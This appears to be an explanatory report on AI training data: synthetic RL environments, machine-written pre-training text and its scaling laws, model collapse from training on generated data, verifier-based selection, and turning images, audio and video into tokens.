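Tencent's 27-billion-parameter model completed 41.0% of the tasks in a benchmark of long office jobs, up from 23.3% before training. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with RL, so the improvement doesn't show how much the generated environments contributed to RL. Choosing training tasks to fill gaps in coverage was associated with a gain of 15.5 points on work that spans several applications. Tencent considers coverage more important than volume, but acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

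Tencent also tried to get more out of a fixed set of tasks by practising weak areas more often and giving more credit to the steps that mattered. These methods often reached similar performance with less than half the updates, but they didn't consistently raise the final success rate. Tencent concludes that further gains depend mainly on the coverage and quality of the tasks.

### The market for environments

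AI companies also buy environments from outside suppliers such as Scale AI, a data company whose researchers led the three main rubric studies above. Scale AI's Chetan Rane estimated in a February 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*) that RL accounted for more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, the company has to build replicas that allow for almost every step a user might take.

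These shares suggest demand was growing quickly, but they come from a seller and don't show how many environments Scale AI built or what they cost. Automated pipelines like Tencent's could lower the price, though developers would still have to pay for checking and repairs.

Rane thinks training in these environments generalises to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations". He already sees AI companies diverging in the tasks they choose to train on, with some concentrating on coding and others on business customers or consumers.

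## Machine-written text as training data

Language models can write ordinary training text as well as tasks for RL. Developers add this synthetic text to pre-training data or use it for supervised fine-tuning. It can supplement scarce human writing in any amount a developer will pay for, but in practice the gains are limited and depend heavily on the kind of text and on what the generating model has already learned.

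### Kinds of synthetic text

A rewrite restates an existing document in another form. For example, a developer gives a language model a web page and asks it to rewrite the page as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) prints several such prompts, one of which includes the instruction "Do not add or alter details. Only restate what is already in the text."

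Synthetic textbook-style text has no source document, so its facts come from the generating model's parameters and may be wrong. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took random keywords from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters about them, often with exercises.

The third kind, used for distillation, is worked solutions written by a stronger model. If a question has a known answer, the developer can throw away solutions that reach a different one.

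Microsoft pioneered the use of textbook-style text in pre-training with its phi models, from 2023 onwards. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of a later version, phi-4, argued that such text particularly helps reasoning once adding web text brings diminishing returns, but acknowledged that it can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues proposed rewriting web pages instead. In October 2026, in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues described rewrites as a standard ingredient of pre-training text.

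### The objection that nothing new goes in

A model learns what it knows from its training data, so it seems that its writing can't teach another model anything the data lacked. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, supports this. If a rewriter has learned only from a certain corpus, then

information about the world in its rewrites ≤ information about the world in the corpus

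The theorem doesn't apply if the rewriter also learned from other text, as it did in most experiments. Roberts and colleagues show a web page about NEPAD, an African development programme, beside a rewrite by a small model called SmolLM2. The rewrite gives 1999 as the year the programme was created, a date that isn't on the original page. SmolLM2 either reproduced the date from its own training data or fabricated it.

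Even when the theorem does apply, it may not matter much. The prime factors of a large number contain no information that isn't already in the number, but finding them can take a huge amount of computing. Similarly, a model trained on a text for a limited time learns only part of what the text contains. Rewriting the text could make more of its content easy to learn.

Rewritten web text seems to work best when mixed with ordinary web text. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. Pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like English were no better on their own than the original pages. But a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the supply of training text was large. The best share of rewrites was usually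 about 30%.

Models trained only on textbook-style text had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds never did.

Style alone doesn't explain the results, because the mixture did better than pure rewrites. The mixture probably works because each kind of text covers something the other lacks, though Kang and colleagues couldn't identify exactly what. Vocabulary doesn't seem to be the reason, since the plain web text had the word frequencies closest to those in the test text. Their web text was also unfiltered, so the rewriter had a lot to clean up, and they didn't count the compute it used.

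Another possibility is that rewrites are a better form of repetition, because ten versions of a page in different words are harder to memorise than ten identical copies. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested this on a 300-million-parameter model with only 200 million tokens of web text. With the number of epochs and the weight decay carefully tuned, the model reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much web text. They measured the loss on ordinary web pages, so the improvement didn't just come from learning to predict the rewriter's style.

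About 3.7 billion tokens of rewrites helped only as much as 96 million more tokens of web text. The rewrites are still useful if no more web text is available.

Synthetic text can also draw connections that the original leaves implicit. Kim and colleagues joined all the rewrites of a document into one long document with the original at the end, which raised the multiplier from 1.48 to 1.64. Putting the original last worked better than putting it first. They suspect this is because the model then has to recover the details from vaguer versions, which is harder than summarising and may teach it more. In another version, they split each document into pieces and inserted reasoning that explained how each piece led to what followed, which raised the multiplier to 1.80.

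All of these gains relied on an outside model, though. Kim and colleagues generated the text with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens. They give reasons to think the improvement isn't only distillation, but a model trained on only 200 million tokens can't follow instructions well enough to do the rewriting itself.

### A model that learns from its own corpus

Roberts and colleagues came much closer to a fair test of the objection. They first trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it to follow rewriting instructions using 4,000 example rewrites by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. These examples came to 7 million tokens, equal to about 0.14% of the corpus, so they could have added little outside knowledge. The rewriter then turned the same pages into maths explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials.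 Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of original pages and rewrites.

The comparison covered four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. At every size, the model trained on the best mixture beat the best one trained on the original pages alone.

Rewriting helped more as compute increased. They measured compute by how many times it would let a model read the whole corpus, and counted the compute used to generate the rewrites as part of the same budget. For the 3-billion-parameter model, rewrites made up 13% of training tokens in the best mix tested with enough compute for three passes, and 71% with enough for 24. In the 71% mix, the model read each original page about 4.7 times and spent the rest of its training on 58 billion tokens of rewrites.

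The loss here is in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The best mixture ended at about 1.16. A model trained for the whole budget on 24 passes through the original pages ended at 1.51, although it had reached 1.24 before it began to overfit. Chai and Xiong found that the loss on a fixed corpus reaches its minimum around the point where another repeat is worth half a fresh token, and beyond that point a developer needs something other than plain repetition.

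I take this as good evidence against the strict form of the objection.

 

The corpus contained everything except those 7 million tokens, and the second model still learned more from it than repetition could teach.

Roberts and colleagues used roughly the same training settings for every run, having tuned them on a small model that read its text once. Better settings for repeated text might narrow the gap, as heavy weight decay did in the earlier Stanford experiments. Rewrites helped less with factual and common-sense questions. On these questions, the 3-billion-parameter model did best on original pages alone until it had compute for more than six passes, and the 550-million-parameter model did so at all but one compute budget. The rewrites also contained mistakes, including wrong sums and invented details, but nobody counted how many.

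### A law for how much to rewrite

To predict the best rewrite fraction, Roberts and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, R is the rewrite fraction and T is the size of the natural corpus. The first two terms are unchanged, but the floor now depends on the rewrite fraction:

E(R) = E0 − λn × ln(1 − (1 − ρn)R) − λs × ln(ρs + (1 − ρs)R)

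The first logarithm gives the cost of taking natural text away, and the second gives the benefit of adding rewrites. λn and λs are the shares of the test text that natural text and rewrites respectively cover better, and ρn and ρs describe how well the other kind covers those shares. The last term is a penalty for repetition:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

(1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the natural text, so the penalty starts after the first pass. P sets the size of the penalty, and s sets how quickly rewrites reduce it.

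The team fitted the floor in a second set of experiments, which had plenty of natural text and used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 as the rewriter. The table compares the floor calculated from the fitted constants with the measured loss of four 22-billion-parameter models.

| Rewrite fraction | Fitted floor (bits per byte) | Measured loss, 22-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.806 | 1.061 |
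| 10% | 0.730 | – |
| 32% | 0.723 | 0.983 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.988 |
| 100% | 0.790 | 1.052 |

Most of the benefit comes with the first 10% of rewrites. The benefit barely changes between 10% and 50%, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

Rewriting also costs compute. The rewriter needs about two operations per parameter to read each token of the original and two more to write each token of the new version. If Nr is the number of parameters in the rewriter, the total is

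compute = 6ND + 4 × Nr × R × D

Training a 3-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 3 = 18 billion operations per token. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a rewrite fraction of 30%, rewriting adds an average of 4 × 1.7 × 0.3 = 2.04 billion operations per training token, or about 11%. With the same rewriter and fraction, rewriting would add about 62% for a model with 550 million parameters and under 2% for one with 22 billion.

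This explains why the best rewrite fraction rises with the compute budget. Roberts and colleagues estimate that it goes from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²² FLOPs. If rewriting took no compute, it would be about 33% at every budget under their law, close to the 30% that Kang and colleagues found without counting the compute for rewriting. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, but it also counts all the compute for the rewrites against one model, though a developer could reuse them for many.

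The four 22-billion-parameter models tested the forecast at 33 times the compute of the largest run used to make it. The model trained with 32% rewrites had the lowest loss, within 1.1% of the prediction. This is an impressive forecast of the loss, but the test is weaker evidence for the best fraction of rewrites, because the losses at 32% and 50% differed by only 0.5%.

### Whether the rewriter sets a ceiling

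Synthetic text would be of little use to frontier developers if a model trained on it could never surpass the model that rewrote it. Roberts and colleagues compared their best 22-billion-parameter model with the SmolLM2 rewriter on 16 sources of text. Their model had a lower loss on 10 of them, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, but its average loss was slightly higher, at 0.983 against 0.972.

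The count of 10 overstates how much the rewrites helped. The model trained without any rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six of the sources, and the four extra wins with rewrites were all by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Instruction training had also made SmolLM2 worse at predicting ordinary text, and the new model beat the version from before that training on only three sources. The results do show that a model can outperform the one that rewrote its training data, but this isn't very surprising because the new model had 13 times as many parameters.

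Much of the improvement in these experiments looks like distillation. A third of the average gain came from one source, computer code. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code, whereas the educational web pages contained almost none, and even in the rewrites less than 1% of lines were code. On Wikipedia text, the gain was only about 0.01. For maths and code, the estimated best fraction rose to 100%, which makes sense if the rewriter had learned more about them than the web pages contained. Accuracy on a set of question-answering tests rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%.

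The quality of the natural text also matters. When Roberts and colleagues switched to DCLM, a better collection of web pages, the best fraction fell to about 8%, and the floor dropped by 0.006 instead of 0.083.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and up to 16 paraphrases of each document. According to Roberts and colleagues, it projects that paraphrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters, and they offer their 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample. But the smaller study measured loss on more text from the same collection as its training data, while the 16 sources include code and social media, which educational web pages lack. Under Roberts and colleagues' own theory, natural text alone has the lowest loss floor when the test text is of the same kind, so both findings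 could be right.

Using a larger model to rewrite text doesn't necessarily produce better training data. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better for pre-training than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. They suggest that large models' output may be less varied, or that these models may follow the instructions differently. Developers can benefit from this result because smaller models cost less to run.

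### Where more synthetic text stops helping

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the benefit of simple rewrites levelled off at about 32 versions of each document. The benefit of long documents with inserted reasoning was still rising at that point, and their lead over simple rewrites had grown from 0.02 at four versions to 0.07 at 32.

A much larger figure comes from Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, who report that gains from synthetic maths text level off near 300 billion tokens. They picked out web pages about maths, extracted the concepts, and combined concepts from different pages into new questions. Language models then wrote the answers. The team trained Llama models on growing amounts of this text and fitted the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, with

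error = B / (Dl + D^β) + E

D is the number of synthetic tokens, E is the error that remains however many there are, and Dl stands for what the model had already learned in pre-training. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| 50 billion (predicted) | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9 | 81.6 |
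| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4 | 83.2 |

The plateau at 300 billion tokens is an extrapolation from training that stopped at 4.5 billion, so it lies at 67 times the largest amount tested. The smaller model is also predicted to overtake the larger one before a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and suggests that at least one of the fitted ceilings is wrong. The gains up to 4.5 billion tokens are well supported, but the 300 billion figure is much less reliable.

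A developer can enlarge a synthetic dataset by generating more from the same sources or by adding new sources, and most studies don't separate the two. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Does Generating More Help?*, using worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. They had a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solve about 1,800 maths and 2,000 physics questions until it had 32 correct solutions to each, and then trained smaller models on between one and 32 solutions per question.

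More solutions kept helping, but by less and less. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.3% on new maths questions after training on one solution per question, 34.7% with eight and 38.6% with 32. The last doubling added about 2 points, much like the earlier ones, but it took 16 more solutions per question instead of one. With a weaker teacher, the same model stopped improving at 16. Guo and colleagues describe the curve as

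accuracy = ceiling − A × r^(−α)

where r is the number of solutions per question and the ceiling depends on the questions and the teacher. Their explanation is that common ideas turn up in the first few solutions, while rare ones take many more attempts to appear.

They then kept the total number of solutions fixed and varied the number of questions. In maths, using all the questions or only a quarter of them, with four times as many solutions each, made little difference when the total was small, but using more questions was better when it was large. In physics, using more questions was better at every total. For the same number of examples, adding solutions to the original questions worked better than adding new questions that the teacher derived from them. Changing how the teacher generated or selected its solutions didn't consistently help.

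That last result seems at odds with the gains from long documents, where arranging the same material differently made a large difference. The results may differ because one study concerns pre-training and the other fine-tuning. Both found limits to what a developer can gain by repeating the same procedure on a fixed source, and those limits matter for the shortage of human text. If the best multiplier, 1.80, held at frontier scale, it would cover less than a year's growth in demand.

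### What developers disclose

Developers disclose the most detail about open datasets. FinePhrase, the collection of SmolLM2 rewrites used in the experiments with plentiful text, contains about 338 million rewrites in each of four styles, or about 1.35 billion documents in total. Nvidia has published a maths collection of 133 billion tokens, which Roberts and colleagues list as a rewritten corpus.

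DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, tested its own synthetic text in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Compared with an earlier synthetic dataset from Nvidia, its text raised average scores on 14 benchmarks by 3.1 points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 2.0 points for one with 3 billion and 2.6 points for one with 8 billion. The gain didn't shrink steadily with model size, which is encouraging, but the company has an interest in the result, and the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

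Developers of larger models say less about their use of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, cite the company's account of Llama 4, which describes a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data between pre-training and RL. They also remark that developers of the largest models rely less on synthetic text than developers of small models do. None of these accounts includes the share of synthetic text in a frontier model's pre-training data.

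Developers may not know exactly how much of their training data is machine-written, because the web now contains a great deal of text written by models. Roberts and colleagues threw out every page collected in 2023 or later to limit the amount of such text in their natural corpus.

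## When training on model output makes models worse

A model that trains on text written by earlier models also learns their mistakes. When this happens over several generations, the models can lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

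Collapse differs from diminishing returns, where each extra batch of synthetic text helps less than the last but does no harm. It also differs from copying a teacher's errors. A student model will probably repeat a date its teacher gets wrong, but errors accumulate only if the student then teaches another model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a mathematical study of models that learn from each other, shows that even a model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if its source learned only from stable data. Large amounts of generated text on the web could cause collapse, but finding such text doesn't prove that collapse has happened.

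### A normal distribution fitted to itself

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the model. Draw n values from the true distribution and calculate their mean and variance. Then draw n new values from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat, using the new values each time.

The first fit is already slightly too narrow. The sample's mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the values are closer to it on average than to the true mean. If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, then on average

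variance after t generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 values per generation, the variance falls by 1% each time, on average. The table shows how often the curve would produce unusual values if its mean stayed correct and its variance fell at that average rate.

| Generation | Variance | More than 1 original standard deviation from the mean | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 32% | 1 in 370 |
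| 10 | 0.90 | 29% | 1 in 620 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 20% | 1 in 8,700 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10% | 1 in 1.4 million |

After 100 generations, moderately unusual values are about a third as common as they were, while extreme ones are nearly 4,000 times rarer.

Statisticians usually correct for the narrow fit by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, and Shumailov and colleagues assume this correction in their proof. The variance averaged over many runs then stays constant, but in almost every run the variance still shrinks towards zero. The random changes multiply, so a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. The average stays constant because a few runs have a huge variance.

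Rare facts can vanish more abruptly. If one document in 1,000 mentions a fact and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A model that exactly copied the frequencies in its sample would then never produce the fact, so no later generation could learn it. A fact that appears in one document in ten would almost certainly survive.

Larger samples make this much slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that the expected number of generations before only one item is left grows in proportion to the sample size. They calculate that with web-sized datasets, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. But rare items disappear long before only one is left, and the calculation covers only sampling error. Real networks also make errors because they can't represent the data perfectly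 or because training doesn't find the best parameters, and more data doesn't necessarily fix those errors.

### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, gave the first prominent demonstration that training on model output can make language models worse. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, they had the model generate the next 64, creating a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations, each time replacing the previous text.

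The test measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model trained on real text scored 34, and later generations were worse, scoring 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Discouraging repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

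The later models mostly wrote text that had a high probability under the first model, as the bell curve example suggests. But they also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced, so they were adding new errors as well as losing variety.

The experiment's design probably made collapse more likely. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so each dataset lacked unusual wording before the next model was trained on it. More importantly, developers normally keep human text in their training data instead of training only on the previous model's output.

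### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset as large as the original. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all the earlier ones. The loss rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept.

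The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, in which the model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is 1, the error after n generations is

replacement: n

accumulation: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By generation i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

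Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output but the dataset grows just as fast:

| Generation | Replacement, fixed size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

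A larger dataset slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it. With accumulation, the error stays bounded even though only 1% of the data is real by generation 100. This is in some ways a harsh test, because no new real data is ever added.

Even when the error is bounded, models may not improve. In the regression model, synthetic data makes every later generation worse than the first. The language models did sometimes improve with accumulation, but they also trained for longer as the dataset grew. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written the original stories, so the "real" text was itself synthetic. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. This looks like early collapse, although it was much slower than with replacement.

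A developer with a fixed budget may be unable to train a model on all the accumulated data. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using the data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the loss appears to stabilise if each model trains on a sample of the accumulated data, but nobody has proved that it must.

### When a small synthetic share stops progress

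Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, also from linear regression. They studied one model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When the dataset is large, its error is approximately

error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of input variables and σ² is the amount of random noise. The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic data differs from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so if p stays fixed, the error can't fall below p² × c².

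Dohmatob and colleagues show that, in their theory, a synthetic share of only 1% can cause this, but the effect is much smaller than at larger shares. If σ² and c² are both 1, a share of 10% gives a floor of 0.01, which the first term reaches at 100 examples per input variable. A share of 1% gives a floor of 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at 10,000 examples per variable. A small share of poor data therefore eventually stops progress, but perhaps only after nearly all of the error has gone.

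The team also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as the training data grew. The researchers expect this to lead to a plateau, or at least much slower progress, but their language experiment didn't establish a plateau.

Both teams can be right because they asked different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with a fixed amount of real data and asked whether error grows without limit over many generations. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a single model keeps improving as both the real and synthetic parts of its dataset grow. In the first case, each generation adds fresh random noise, which matters less as data accumulates. In the second, every synthetic example contains the same underlying error, so adding more examples doesn't cancel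 it out.

The teams also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing, while for Dohmatob and colleagues it can mean that more data stops helping. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulation avoids collapse.

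Neither theory accounts for synthetic data that improves on the real data in some way, as the rewrites in the pre-training experiments seem to have done. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula is a better guide to what happens when low-quality generated text gets into a dataset unnoticed.

### Selecting the good output

Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. If a verifier or a person removes the bad examples, the selection adds information that the model didn't have. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), by some of the researchers behind the pessimistic result, studies this approach.

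They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. The network often produced an accurate answer but ranked a worse one first. When it generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was within 1% of the correct answer on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate on only 19.2%.

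Feng and colleagues then used the network's answers to train new networks. A network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, even though it had 50 times as many training examples. When a perfect verifier removed every answer that was off by more than 1%, accuracy nearly doubled.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the generator is wrong with probability p. If the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones, correct answers remain in the majority as long as

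(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, or p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and perfectly wrong above it. Without selection, the threshold is 50%. If a verifier keeps all the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, the threshold rises to 80%. With a generator that is wrong 70% of the time, this verifier keeps 30 correct answers and about 18 wrong ones out of every 100, so the classifier still learns the right rule.

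The switch is more gradual in real tasks. In the eigenvalue experiment, the new network overtook the original at a threshold of about 65%, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts roughly half of the wrong answers.

The team also tested news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A new model trained on the best eighth of these summaries beat one trained on all the human-written ones. But the verifier ranked the summaries by how many words they shared with the human versions, so the method still needed people to summarise every article. The final test also measured shared words, which favours a model trained on summaries selected that way.

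Choosing a verifier is harder without such reference answers. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select the training data worked about as well as choosing at random. Letting the original Llama-2 model select from its own summaries worked better, and the model trained on that selection outperformed the original. The larger set of articles contained material that the original hadn't trained on, so this result doesn't mean a model can improve without outside information.

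Selection can also make the loss of rare material worse. A filter that keeps text a model rates as probable will remove unusual facts along with errors. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) points out that many selection methods assume access to the full target distribution or to a perfect judge, and that applying them to only part of the data introduces its own bias. A unit test partly avoids this problem because it will accept an unusual program if it works.

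### Evidence from the web and released models

In 2025, Sun and colleagues reported that generated text made up as much as 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. That figure doesn't apply to the whole web, and it doesn't show how much generated text gets through developers' filters.

None of the experiments above tested a commercial model over successive generations, so they can't show whether collapse has happened in practice. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index kept rising up to September 2026, which would be hard to explain if models had collapsed severely. But a gradual loss of rare knowledge or unusual styles might not show up in benchmark scores. To detect it, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on web text from before 2023 and the other on web text from after, and compare how well they predict rare human writing.

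Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare material but don't expect a catastrophic rise in error, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. This is a judgement about which experiments are realistic, and two of the four authors also worked on the accumulation study. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, still warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse.

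Leading developers have some protection, since they already hold large collections of text from before generated writing became common. But those collections don't cover later events, and Shumailov and colleagues warn that new human writing may become harder to find for anyone who can't tell it apart from generated text.

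## Adding images, audio and video to pre-training

Images, audio and video could add to the training data that developers get from text. A language model can only process tokens, so developers first have to convert these media into tokens. The conversion method affects the cost of training and estimates of how much data these media could add.

### How pictures and sound become tokens

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The simplest way to convert an image into tokens is to cut it into small squares, called patches, and turn each patch into one vector. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized their images to 224 by 224 pixels and used patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each image became 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every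 pixel has a red, green and blue value. The model multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned parameters to get the patch's vector.

Images with more pixels need more tokens or larger patches. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allowed up to 1,536 tokens per image, enough for a picture of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the same picture would take about 8,000 tokens.

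Developers can also use a separate program to convert each piece of an image or sound into a token, an entry from a fixed list much like a vocabulary. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, converted each second of audio into 40 tokens from a list of about 4,000. A model can then learn to predict the next piece of a sound or image in the same way it learns to predict the next word.

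For video, a developer can pick some of the frames and convert each one to tokens as a separate image. The table shows how many tokens one minute takes at 256 tokens per frame and 40 tokens per second of sound, assuming speech of 150 words a minute and about four tokens for every three words.

| One minute of | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, written down | 150 × 4/3 | 200 |
| Sound | 60 × 40 | 2,400 |
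| Video with sound, 1 frame per second | 60 × 256 + 2,400 | 17,760 |
| Video with sound, 24 frames per second | 1,440 × 256 + 2,400 | 371,040 |

Even at one frame per second, a minute of video takes as many tokens as about 13,000 words of text.

### Late fusion and native training

In late fusion, a developer connects a trained language model to an image encoder, a separately trained network that turns images into vectors describing their content. The developer then trains the combined model further on images and text. In native multimodal pre-training, a single model trains on text and other media from the start.

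Late fusion is more common because it reuses networks that were expensive to train. According to Wu and colleagues, its drawback is that the two parts were trained separately, on different data and with different objectives.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. A model can contain an image encoder and still learn everything from scratch, and some developers call a model native even though it starts from a trained language model. Two studies that seem to compare native training with late fusion may therefore be testing different things.

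### How much data these media could add

In the 2024 revision of their study of text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, and that the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the videos to 1,350 trillion. They gave no range of uncertainty for the image and video figures, which depend on the rate they used to convert pictures into text tokens. Their table has no entry for audio.

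If all images and video were as useful as text, they would make the stock of training data about four times as large. Demand for training tokens more than doubles every year, so this would postpone a shortage by about two years at most.

A model probably learns less from a token of video than from a token of text. Successive video frames are often nearly identical, so most of the tokens in one frame repeat information from the previous one. Audio also takes more tokens than text to record the same words, with a minute of speech taking 2,400 tokens as audio and only 200 as text. The extra tokens record the speaker's accent and tone of voice, but they add little knowledge of subjects like history or chemistry.

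Much of the material also comes without text. Wu and colleagues calculated the loss only on text tokens, so their models used images to predict the accompanying words but never had to predict the images themselves. Such a model would learn nothing from a silent video without a caption. Developers can have another model write the missing captions, but then they depend on synthetic text again.

Repeating images or audio helps less than repeating text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that five passes over 5 billion tokens of images or audio helped less than one pass over about 15 billion different tokens. Their formula for repetition has the same form as the one Muennighoff and colleagues used for text. If changes in the rest of the mixture made no difference, the new result implies that repeating a set of images or recordings could never make it worth more than about 3.5 times a single pass,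 compared with 16 times for text.

### Competition and synergy

Even a plentiful supply of images would be of limited use if learning from them made a model worse at text. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, introduced a way to measure this. They compared a model trained on two media with two separate models, each trained on one medium with the same number of tokens of it. If the joint model does worse, the media are in competition, and if it does better, there is synergy. Their formula has roughly this form:

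joint loss = average of the two separate losses − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

S is the reduction in loss from learning from both media. The last two terms are the increase in loss from sharing one network, and they shrink as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D grow. Suppose S is 0.05 and the last two terms total 0.08 for a small model. The joint loss is then 0.03 higher than the average of the separate losses. If a larger model brings that total down to 0.04, the joint loss is 0.01 lower than the average. Aghajanyan and colleagues use the term "competition barrier" for the point where the two effects are equal.

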